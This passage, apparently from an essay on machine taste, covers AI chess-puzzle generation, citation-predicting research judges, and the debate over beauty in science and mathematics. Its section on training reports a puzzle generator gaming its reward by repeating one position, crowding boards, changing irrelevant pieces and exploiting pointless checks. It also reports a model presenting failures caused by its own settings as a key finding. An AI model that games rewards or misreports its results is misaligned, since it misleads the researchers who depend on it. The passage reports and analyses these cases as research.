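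They searched for the weights that ranked the good examples highest, as measured by average precision. This is calculated by going down the ranking, taking the share of positions so far that are good each time a good one appears, and averaging those shares. If the first and third of three positions are good, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The best formula used only two measurements. The first, with a weight of 0.8, was how deep Stockfish had to search before it first found the solution. The second, with a weight of 0.1, was a penalty for capturing valuable pieces, since captures are among the first moves that people consider.

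On 41 other hand-picked positions, the formula had an average precision of 0.74, compared with about 0.55 for a random order. That is a moderate success, though the score is probably slightly too high, because Feng and colleagues used the same 41 positions to choose between this formula and two others.

The formula also may not measure what players enjoy. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, its scores correlated at 0.34 with the puzzles' difficulty for users but at only 0.02 with their popularity. Azlan Iqbal, whose program Chesthetica scores the beauty of chess positions, had earlier found that positions did not score higher if engines took longer to solve them. Popularity is a poor measure of beauty too, since users may vote against a puzzle just because they failed it. But a reward based mainly on search depth could easily produce puzzles that are hard without being beautiful.

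### How the generator exploited the reward

Training raised the reward, and the share of the network's positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. The best network trained only on Lichess puzzles reached 0.4%, and 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles themselves pass. Nearly all of the gain came from more positions passing the counter-intuitiveness test, while the share with a unique solution stayed around 20%.

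That result took several attempts, because the generator repeatedly earned the reward without making better puzzles. In the first runs, it produced one passing position over and over, which brought the average reward close to the maximum. Later in training, its output degraded to mostly illegal positions. A bonus for unpredictable output prevented the repetition, but the generator earned the bonus by crowding the board with pieces, and the reward never rose above zero.

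Feng and colleagues then withheld the reward from positions that were too similar to earlier ones. At first they compared only the boards, roughly by counting how many pieces had changed. The generator began changing pieces irrelevant to the solution, so the boards looked different but the puzzle was the same. They stopped this by also comparing the solutions' moves. These checks, together with a filter that withheld the reward when the generator's output became too predictable, kept training stable for thousands of steps.

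To keep the positions realistic, the researchers also penalized the generator for drifting too far from what it had learned on Lichess and mixed 100,000 good Lichess puzzles into its training. It still tended to add pieces, and more than 30% of its puzzles had more of some piece than a player has at the start of a game, such as three black knights. Giving these positions no reward reduced the share to about 5%. The rule is crude, because a player can legitimately have two queens after promoting a pawn, but such positions are rare in real games.

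Even after filtering, some positions scored well because the losing side could give a series of pointless checks. Each check delays the outcome, so Stockfish has to search deeper to find the solution, which raises the score. A human solver has more moves to calculate for no benefit. This is a simple form of taste-hacking, which the researchers could recognize because they looked at the puzzles as well as the scores.

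### What players and experts thought

Eight strong players then rated 40 puzzles, ten from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect). Two of the sets were chosen automatically by taking the puzzles with the highest counter-intuitiveness scores from a million Lichess positions and a million of the generator's. The third set came from a booklet of AI puzzles that people had helped select, and the fourth came from chess books. All four sets had the same mix of themes, such as sacrifices.

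| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Generator, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| AI booklet, chosen with human help | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |

The first two rows are the most informative to compare because their puzzles were selected in the same way. The generator's puzzles scored 0.47 higher for fun than the Lichess puzzles, so training seems to have improved something players notice, although players also found the positions less realistic. The booklet scored another 0.60 higher. Some of that gap may come from the other generators that contributed to the booklet, but much of it is probably due to the people who chose the puzzles.

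The booklet's lead over the chess books is less convincing. It was only 0.09 for creativity, on ten puzzles from each source. The book puzzles also had to pass the two engine tests that had guided the generator, which may have excluded some of the best ones. Feng and colleagues thank the raters for feedback, given in several rating tasks, that helped direct the project, so some of the eight may have influenced the work they were judging.

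Three well-known chess writers then reviewed the booklet: Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report that all three admired one puzzle in which White gives up both rooks. White checks with one rook, leaving both open to capture, then quietly moves the queen back to the far corner, where it guards against Black's checks and prepares a decisive attack. Levitt praised the paradox of the sacrifice and the geometry of the long queen move. Sadler also liked the geometry, and found it typical of engines and hard for people to spot.

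They criticized some positions as trivial and others as unrealistic, and said the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies, which are composed puzzles with few pieces. Levitt thought the compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level". Sadler said a puzzle loses its interest when one side's pieces are clearly misplaced or when a complicated solution wins only a pawn.

Apart from the double rook sacrifice, the experts chose different favorites, and Veeriah and colleagues conclude that beauty in chess is highly subjective. That may be true, but these choices are weak evidence for it, because each expert named only a few favorites out of dozens of puzzles. Even people with similar tastes could easily have named different ones. Having every expert rate every puzzle, as in Amabile's technique for expert panels, would have shown how much the experts disagreed.

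The experts also saw only a tiny part of what the system produced. It generated about 4 million positions, which the researchers ranked by reward and sorted by theme, using programs that detect patterns such as a sacrifice or an attacking retreat. With help from strong players, people then looked through the top 50 for each theme and kept a few. The researchers list 43 themes, so they examined at most 2,150 positions, or about one in 1,900. The reward and the detectors did most of this narrowing, which is impressive for such simple measures, but people still had to make the final selection. Chess players at Google had earlier found positions chosen by reward alone enjoyable but less creative than those in books. The detectors also flagged many dull examples, such as a rook retreat that was only a defensive move, because the researchers could not define when a theme is central to a puzzle.

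The review is therefore good evidence that the system can produce a puzzle that experts find beautiful, but weak evidence that it can pick one out unaided. The reviewers' praise is also not entirely independent of the system, because Feng and colleagues had taken examples for tuning the reward, and definitions for many of the themes, from books by Avni and Levitt.

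## Can a model tell which research ideas are worth pursuing?

Research taste is taste in choosing what to work on, which includes finding a promising question and picking an approach that could answer it. A chess engine can confirm a puzzle's solution in seconds, but it can take years to find out whether a research idea was worth the effort. Because an exciting idea may fail and a dull-sounding one may open up a field, researchers usually measure research taste by how ideas turn out.

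An alternative is to ask experts. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes the survey that produced the 25,139 expert ratings mentioned earlier, in which 6,749 scientists judged ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Judge models agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the strongest general models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. But the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new, so a model trained on their ratings would learn those preferences too.

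### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and impact as the total number of citations a paper is expected to receive. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers other researchers had cited more.

For training, they paired papers from the same narrow subject and about the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. They kept a pair if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count, so counts of 20 and 12 qualify but 100 and 80 do not. This produced 720,341 pairs from papers published through 2024, about 83% in physics and 4% in mathematics.

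The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons in writing, and picks one. During training it judges each pair eight times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes each answer more or less likely in the future according to

(reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 0.58 and each wrong one scores −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the pair has almost no effect, so the judge learns mostly from pairs that it sometimes gets wrong.

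The test used 1,000 new pairs of papers with larger citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge before and after training, and of a version trained only on computer science papers.

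| Papers | Before training | After training | Trained on computer science only | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 83.5% | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 81.2% | 70.9% | 77.4% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 77.4% | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.7% | 76.4% | 81.6% |

The trained judge's overall lead over GPT-5.4 is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Its lead in mathematics was larger as a percentage, but the percentages imply only about 204 mathematics pairs, so it got about ten more right. The more impressive result is that a fairly small model caught up with a much stronger general one.

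Training only on computer science raised the judge's accuracy in mathematics by 3.4 points, about a third of the gain from training on every field, so some of what makes a computer science paper successful seems to apply to mathematics. The rest of the gain may come from what is particular to other fields, or just from more data, since the version trained on computer science had only about a tenth as many pairs. Transfer to biology was weaker still. Training on all the original fields raised accuracy on 160 pairs of biology preprints from 65.0% to 70.6%, which is nine more pairs judged correctly.

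The judge did equally well on later papers. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs from 2025, up from 71.7% before training. It scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs of papers published after its base model was released, so it can't have memorized how those papers fared.

These scores are much higher than Gangloff's AUROC of 0.591 for predicting which individual results later papers would cite, but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Tong and colleagues left out close calls, which most need taste. This matters especially in mathematics, where papers collect few citations. The main test required a gap of at least 32 citations in mathematics, so each pair contains a paper with unusually many citations. For the 2025 test, Tong and colleagues lowered that minimum to 12 and still found only 104 pairs. Recognizing a highly cited paper is useful, but a mathematician choosing a problem usually has to compare several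 that all look ordinary.

### What citations reward besides merit

Researchers often cite a paper because it is useful. Those who use a standard dataset, for example, cite it even if it was routine to assemble. Citations are at best evidence of interestingness, and only of the kind that quickly leads to more papers. Some ideas go unnoticed for years before becoming influential, but for the 2025 test, Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, when the newest papers were about seven months old.

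One of the judge's printed explanations shows the criteria it learned. The judge correctly predicted that a paper about an optimization algorithm would get more citations than one about generating training data. Its reasons included the topic's relevance, citation momentum, and that optimization algorithms stay in use while data-generation methods change often. These are good reasons to predict more citations, but they would apply to any competent paper on the same topic.

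An author's fame might also influence the judge. It isn't given names, but it could infer from a topic which well-known group is likely to be behind a paper. To test this, Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subject. They also collected 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were very similar. Training raised the accuracy of both sizes of judge they tested by 8.3 to 11.8 points on both sets. This means the judge has learned more than which authors and topics are popular.

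It is harder to tell whether the judge has learned to recognize merit. Without further training, it picked the paper with better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs from ICLR, a machine learning conference. It also picked the paper with more online attention, such as news stories and social media posts, in 86.3% of another set of pairs. The review scores are better evidence of merit, but that test was easy because it compared submissions from the top and bottom tenths of each year, typically about 6 points apart on a 10-point scale. The online attention result suggests the judge may partly have learned what makes an abstract appealing.

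### Turning the judge into a reward

Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge as a reward model for Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up. It is hard to score a single idea, so Thinker writes eight, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is its share of wins:

reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1).

An idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Because every win is another idea's loss, the eight rewards always average 0.5, whether the ideas are good or bad. The average reward therefore can't show whether training is working, so Tong and colleagues needed a separate evaluation.

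Thinker and its untrained version each proposed follow-ups to the same 200 papers, and three language models predicted by majority vote which follow-up would get more citations. The 30-billion-parameter Thinker won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than those used in training. Its win rate was 61.0% against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

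No person judged the ideas or carried them out. Tong and colleagues justify using the three models' majority vote by its 84.4% accuracy on the published pairs. But published papers describe completed work, whereas Thinker was told to write an abstract as if for a typical paper. In one printed example, the untrained version reports that its method succeeded on reasoning and coding tasks, in experiments that never took place. A judge asked to predict citations may reward an idea for such invented results.

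As a control, Tong and colleagues also trained Thinker with a judge that had learned nothing from citations. This version beat the untrained Thinker 73.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the version trained with Scientific Judge. Since evenly matched versions would each win 50% of the time, nearly three-quarters of the improvement came without any training on citations. Much of it could come from learning to write abstracts that language models prefer, which the three evaluators would favor whether or not the ideas were better. The remaining 8.5 points are better evidence that the judge learned something from citations that helps in choosing ideas, but a panel of researchers would need to confirm it.

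### Comparing proposals with later research

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models choose the same research that people choose. They had models search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals. The models received no guidance, an assigned topic, a map of the area's common tasks and methods, or a topic plus access to other models' earlier proposals. The researchers compared more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers released in those areas between January and August 2026.

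One score compares the sources that papers and proposals cite. The similarity of two documents is the number of sources they share divided by the number that either one cites. Suppose one human paper cites sources a, b, c and d, another cites e, f, g and h, and two proposals cite a, b, c and a, b. The proposals' best similarities to a human paper are 3/4 and 2/4, which average 0.625. Looking from the other side, the first paper's best similarity to a proposal is 3/4 and the second's is 0, which average 0.375. The score combines the two averages:

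2 × 0.625 × 0.375 / (0.625 + 0.375) ≈ 0.47.

The combined score is high only if the proposals resemble human papers and cover the range of what people work on. Here they did not cover the second paper's part of the literature, so the score fell.

The other score compares ideas. A language model summarizes each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and a judge model decides whether a paper and a proposal agree on each part. A part of a human paper counts as matched if any of the five most similar proposals agrees with it. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer agreements count for more. The type of contribution gets almost no weight, because most human papers share theirs with another.

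The table shows how often a human paper on machine learning systems had a match among other human papers and among the proposals of two models given no guidance.

| Part of the idea | Other human papers | Weight | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 1.82 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 1.23 | 17.6% | 1.1% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 4.65 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 3.79 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

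A human paper that matches on problem and motivation but not on approach or plan scores (1.82 + 1.23) / 11.49, or about 0.27. Approach and plan therefore account for almost three-quarters of the score, and human papers seldom match one another on these either.

For that reason, Zhong and colleagues report the models' scores relative to the human level, which is how well the 2026 papers match one another. That level was only 16% to 21% for citations and 11% to 14% for ideas. Across all models and areas, the proposals averaged about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Even when models wrote up to 17 times as many proposals, their scores stayed far below the human level.

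Part of the gap exists because people had access to newer work. Someone publishing in June 2026 could have read papers from that January, and two groups may have reacted to the same new model or result, while the proposals could draw only on work from before 2026. However, models that may have seen the 2026 papers in training did no better, averaging 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models.

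### Where the proposals differ

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a community works on but miss the approaches it takes. For example, some language models are divided into components called experts, and moving an expert into fast memory takes time. To reduce this delay, one 2026 paper adjusts the model so that it tends to reuse experts it has just used. A proposal by Qwen3.8-27B addresses the same delay by predicting which experts to fetch in advance, without changing the model. Another Qwen3.8-27B proposal did match the paper's approach.

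The evidence for this conclusion depends on how broadly one defines a direction. Zhong and colleagues labeled documents by task and method. In research on automating science, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals covered most of the tasks and methods that people used, provided the model was assigned a topic. They covered at most about half of people's combinations of the two. The gap was already wide for specific problems. In the table, DeepSeek's proposals for this area reached about 4% of the human level on problems and 6% on approaches. In the other three areas, they did worse on approaches than on problems, but still reached only 4% to 12% of the human level on problems.

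A low score doesn't show that a proposal is bad, since fetching experts in advance might work better than reusing them. Zhong and colleagues say that matching doesn't measure merit. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest. Its proposals may have been vague enough to match many papers.

Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, to find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or weak ideas. The reviewers did not know the source of each document. The table gives average scores out of 100, and each row covers 48 documents.

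| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that matched a proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers that matched no proposal | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals that matched no paper | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The unmatched proposals had the lowest expected success, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a sign of weaker directions. But reviewers rated them only 1.3 points lower overall than the matched proposals, so having a match made little difference to an idea's rating.

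The comparison with human papers is also somewhat unfair to the proposals. Reviewers saw each paper's abstract, which usually reports what the researchers found, and a project seems more likely to succeed when its abstract reports good results. People tend not to publish projects that fail, whereas the proposals hadn't been filtered for success. The blinding was imperfect too. Reviewers labeled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for the human papers. If reviewers are biased against machine work, as the experiments on poetry and music suggest, this could have lowered the proposals' scores.

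The models were also mostly small or inexpensive ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Proposals from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored slightly above the human papers for soundness and clearly above them for presentation and contribution, but the review included only 16 of its proposals. The strongest current models might do considerably better.

### Judging finished work and choosing what to do

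Predicting citations is much easier than proposing research ideas, which is why a judge can match GPT-5.4 at predicting citations while other models propose ideas that hardly resemble what people go on to do. Scientific Judge reads what two papers found and chooses between them, and people have already thought both papers worth writing. A model writing a proposal for IdeaTaste has tens of thousands of earlier papers to build on, but it can't read the results of the work it proposes. It has to find a problem, choose one of many possible approaches, and guess whether that approach will work.

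Other evidence that models are good at assessing finished work comes from peer review. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard study of unpublished papers, in which former journal editors preferred AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of cases. A good review mostly requires finding problems in research that someone else has already planned and carried out.

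Novelty is harder to judge because it depends on everything other people have done. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different judgments of the same ideas. A program that used such a judge to choose its projects might choose differently after a minor change to the instructions.

In political science, models seem weaker at proposing questions than at designing studies, the opposite of the weakness Zhong and colleagues describe. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics and compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. People and models graded the pairs blind. GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the 2026 models' designs won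 more often than not. Most models still failed to propose better questions than Snyder's.

The two results may be compatible, since a design can be convincing without resembling anything that researchers later do. Hall and Myers also included much stronger models than Zhong and colleagues, and some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so newer methods could give a model an advantage. But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, and Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in their field may not be a well-defined target. If all the graders had chosen at random, every model would have scored near 50%, so a model that scores well below that must lack something that at least some graders, perhaps the AI ones, consistently prefer.

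A more demanding test is to let models carry out their ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked models to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The target was a single method that had already proved successful, so most human attempts would probably also fall short of it. Still, the models chose the approaches that failed, and the result did not depend on reviewers' opinions.

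### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch has also tested models on tasks its staff do. An October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts as failing. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. This fits the pattern in IdeaTaste better than the one in political science.

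Research taste also includes deciding which results matter. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so strictly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who noticed the cause would have fixed the limit and run the study again.

Newer models had the same trouble in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

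That preference matters if a model both proposes ideas and decides which to pursue. It might still rank its own ideas sensibly against one another, but it would be a poor judge between its own idea and a colleague's. The same bias could have lowered Thinker's win rates against stronger models, because the three models it competed against were also the judges. Thinker's ideas may therefore have been somewhat better than those rates suggest.

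## Is human taste the right standard for a machine?

Most experiments so far score a model by how closely its judgments match people's, which treats every disagreement as the model's mistake. When GPT-5 and people disagreed about which board games were fair, researchers could compare both with perfect play, and GPT-5 was closer. Beauty and interestingness have no such check, so human judgment is a natural standard for them. But if a model and a panel of mathematicians disagree about a theorem, either may have poor taste, or they may just have different needs.

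### Beauty as evidence of truth

Human taste would be a good standard if beautiful ideas tended to be true. Physics is the best place to test this, because an experiment can show that a beautiful theory is false.

The physicist Paul Dirac argued in a 1963 *Scientific American* article that it is more important for equations to be beautiful than for them to fit experiment. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, whose first equation for the electron was beautiful and took relativity into account. It disagreed with measurements of hydrogen, so Schrödinger published an approximate version that left out relativity. Dirac thought he should have trusted the first one, because the disagreement arose only from the electron's spin, which nobody knew about yet. This example is weak support for Dirac's argument, because the first equation describes particles without spin and so was the wrong one for the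 electron. Dirac's own equation of 1928 is a better example. It included spin and led him to predict the positron, which Carl Anderson detected in 1932.

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister argues that scientists come to find a property beautiful because successful theories have had it. On this account, taste works like a running average of past success, so it lags when successful theories start to look different. For example, astronomers had built planetary orbits out of circles for centuries, and many disliked Kepler's ellipses even though the ellipses fitted the observations better.

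The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that judging theories by their beauty has misled particle physicists. Many physicists thought it ugly that the mass of the Higgs boson seemed to depend on huge quantities canceling to dozens of decimal places. Supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner, makes these quantities cancel automatically, and many expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partners. By 2018, it had found the Higgs boson but none of the partners. Defenders of supersymmetry can reply that the partners may be too heavy for the collider to produce, and that physicists need some way to choose among theories when data are scarce. Hossenfelder would rather physicists concentrated on contradictions within theories, or between theories and data.

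If Dirac was right, a model trained on past taste would learn a signal of truth that it could apply to new theories. If McAllister is right, the model would judge theories well in ordinary periods but underrate the correct one during a scientific revolution. Hossenfelder's case is the most worrying for anyone who measures a model's taste by its agreement with experts, because so many physicists shared the same preference. A model could have matched their judgments up to the noise ceiling and made the same mistake.

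These examples don't show how often beauty is a good guide, because people remember the beautiful theories that succeeded and a few famous failures. A fair test would need theories that physicists rated for beauty before anyone tested them, including those since forgotten.

### Beauty as evidence of fruitfulness

In mathematics a proof already settles what is true, so beauty would have to be evidence of something else, such as whether an idea leads to more good mathematics. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, calls beauty one of the most reliable signs that mathematicians have found the right way to see something. His example comes from algebra. Normally, a conversion that respects addition and scaling can't turn two coordinates into one without losing information. In 1962 William Leavitt constructed algebras in which one coordinate can replace several. About forty years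 later, mathematicians recognized these as the simplest members of a large family of algebras, each of which comes from a diagram of points and arrows. They could read many of an algebra's properties directly off its diagram.

The case of Leavitt's theorem is a good example of beauty helping people understand something. It is weaker evidence that beauty predicts fruitfulness, because the beautiful picture didn't exist in 1962. Someone judging the theorem at the time would have seen mainly a strange exception to a familiar rule.

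John von Neumann thought relying on beauty alone was dangerous. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (Woit, 2022) quotes his 1947 warning that a field far from its empirical sources may split into insignificant branches and become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". Woit thinks this describes what happened to string theory. Von Neumann thought a field could be protected by neighboring subjects that are still in touch with the empirical world, or by people with exceptionally good taste. In a comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Will Sawin pointed out that systems for writing formal proofs would probably learn mostly from synthetic data, so their taste might depend on how that data is constructed. Such a system could drift in the way von Neumann feared unless something outside it, such as human taste, corrected it.

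### Whether a strong prover must already have taste

In a 2022 talk at the Fields Institute, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, Timothy Gowers argued that the ability to prove statements is closely tied to the ability to tell interesting ones from boring ones. He said that a program without the second ability would be extremely limited in what it could prove. He therefore disagreed with people who suggest that computers will be good at proving statements but will need humans to tell them which ones are worth proving.

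Long proofs are out of reach for a program that cannot tell which steps are promising. Suppose a proof needs ten intermediate statements and the program can generate 50 candidates for each. There are 50¹⁰, or almost 10¹⁷, possible sequences. If the program can identify the three most promising candidates at each step, only 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, remain.

Gowers also argued that a statement's interest depends partly on objective features of how it fits into existing mathematics, so a computer could learn to recognize interesting statements. Gangloff's results somewhat support this, since 15 measurable features of a new theorem predicted fairly well whether mathematicians would single it out.

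Márton Balázs agrees that taste is needed to find one's way but draws the opposite conclusion about machines. *The Power of Beauty and Elegance* (2026), written in September, contrasts the enormous knowledge and computing power of language models with the human intuition for beauty and elegance. He thinks models are still very far from a useful sense of either, though he says his own understanding is limited. If models can outperform human mathematicians without such a sense, he expects human mathematics to become an exotic art with little funding.

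The results of the following two months count against Balázs's view. In August, Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that if models were better than everyone at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced far more results, because they work so fast. OpenAI's mass release followed in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. OpenAI's results also seem to have taken, on average, far too little computing for a blind search. So the models must have a decent sense of which steps are promising, whether or not that counts as a sense of beauty.

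That doesn't show that they know which theorems are worth proving. OpenAI had given its model a list of problems. A prover can learn from experience to choose good intermediate steps, because it finds out whether each one helped, but it can't learn from a finished proof whether the theorem was worth proving. Gowers's argument is therefore strongest for choices inside a proof.

There is little direct evidence about whether a model's taste in choosing theorems improves with its proving ability. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the models that agreed best with people were not the strongest reasoners, but the study was too small to settle the question. A better experiment would ask models of very different proving ability to rank the same unfamiliar theorems, and compare their rankings with specialists' rankings.

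### Concepts that suit human minds

Gowers's talk was partly a response to an essay by Akshay Venkatesh. As Woit describes it, Venkatesh imagined a machine called Alephzero that works through a whole series of graduate textbooks and is then available to every mathematician, and asked what would happen in the next ten years. Venkatesh was more concerned with how the machine would change mathematicians' taste than with whether it would share that taste.

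A later essay, Venkatesh's *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* (2025), explains how some of what mathematicians like may reflect the limits of human memory and attention. It compares two solutions to an Olympiad problem, one by Venkatesh and one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem is to find the positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large n. Only a = b = 1 works. Venkatesh's reflex was to work modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. AlphaProof worked modulo ab + 1, which usually isn't prime.

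People prefer to work modulo a prime because division then works much as it does in the ordinary arithmetic they learned at school. Modulo 6, by contrast, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both leave a remainder of 2, but canceling the 2s would give 1 = 4, which is false. Venkatesh made an error of this kind in the first version of his solution. AlphaProof has different limits and no particular reason to prefer primes.

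Economy can also mean different things to people and programs. With a theorem-proving program called OTTER, William McCune showed that a single axiom is enough to define a group:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

The definition uses the fewest axioms possible, but Venkatesh says he could never teach from it, and the roughly thirty-line mechanical proof is very hard for a person to follow.

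Despite these examples, human taste can still be the right standard for work that people will read. Srivastava compares a result that nobody understands to a sealed box, since using a theorem requires knowing what its conditions mean and when they hold. A judge model that picks theorems for a journal should therefore share the limits of the journal's readers. A model that helps an automated prover choose its next step doesn't need those limits, and scoring it by agreement with people could make the prover worse.

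Human preferences also change as tools do. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) reports Venkatesh's view that mathematicians will value problems less as they become easier to solve. Optimization was once more central to pure mathematics, but in the mid-twentieth century computers reduced many of its proofs to calculation, and it now belongs more to applied mathematics. Venkatesh also cites an appendix to one of his own papers, which builds an elaborate theory just to determine whether one number is positive or negative. He likes the theory but would not have developed it if a machine could have found the answer.

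Fashion may even have contributed to a serious mistake. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved a famous problem of Gauss's. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, and recognized it as essentially valid only after others had proved the same result. Heegner was an outsider, and he relied on imprecise older work. Venkatesh suggests that the proof's explicit, computational style had also gone out of fashion. A test based on number theorists' opinions in 1955 would have rewarded a model for ignoring Heegner's proof.

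### What chess players learned from engines

Chess shows what can happen when a machine's taste differs from people's and they can check whether its taste is good. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, an essay on mathematical taste, describes how it revived a class of sacrifices that players had long dismissed as unsound. Top players studied its games and revised their own taste. The essay gives no data on how many players did so, and they may have adopted the sacrifices mainly because AlphaZro won with them. But McAllister thinks taste develops this way anyway, with people coming to see beauty in what has already succeeded.

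Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether such ideas can be taught. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts, which they represented as patterns of activity that distinguish the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. Four grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

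All four players improved after studying AlphaZero's solutions. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. In total, they answered 13 out of 52 puzzles correctly before and 24 out of 52 afterwards. That is promising, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and players might improve with practice alone. The study also reverses the usual comparison, since it counted a player's answer as correct if it matched the machine's.

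The grandmasters' comments are more relevant to taste. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's defenses so much that in one variation White can safely give up the queen for lesser pieces, even though the extra bishop move looks wasted. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The comment on a plan to advance a pawn in front of White's own king was "not natural". So the grandmasters could appreciate some ideas they had not found themselves, and an expert's low rating at first sight may change after study.

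Researchers could test a model's taste in mathematics by asking specialists to rank some theorems, giving them the model's reasons for preferring one, and asking them to rank the theorems again a month later. Other specialists would need to read equally fluent reasons for a theorem chosen at random, because language models can argue persuasively for almost anything.

Even so, mathematics has nothing like winning a game to show that an unfamiliar taste is good. The closest substitute may be usefulness to another field. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor said that almost the only sure sign of a worthwhile research direction is that its results turn out to be the tool another field needs. AI mathematics has come close to this once. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich describes how people used ideas from OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture to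 settle the sum-product problem a week later. This standard doesn't depend on anyone finding the original proof beautiful, but it is usually slow and misses good ideas that are never used elsewhere.

### Choosing what matters

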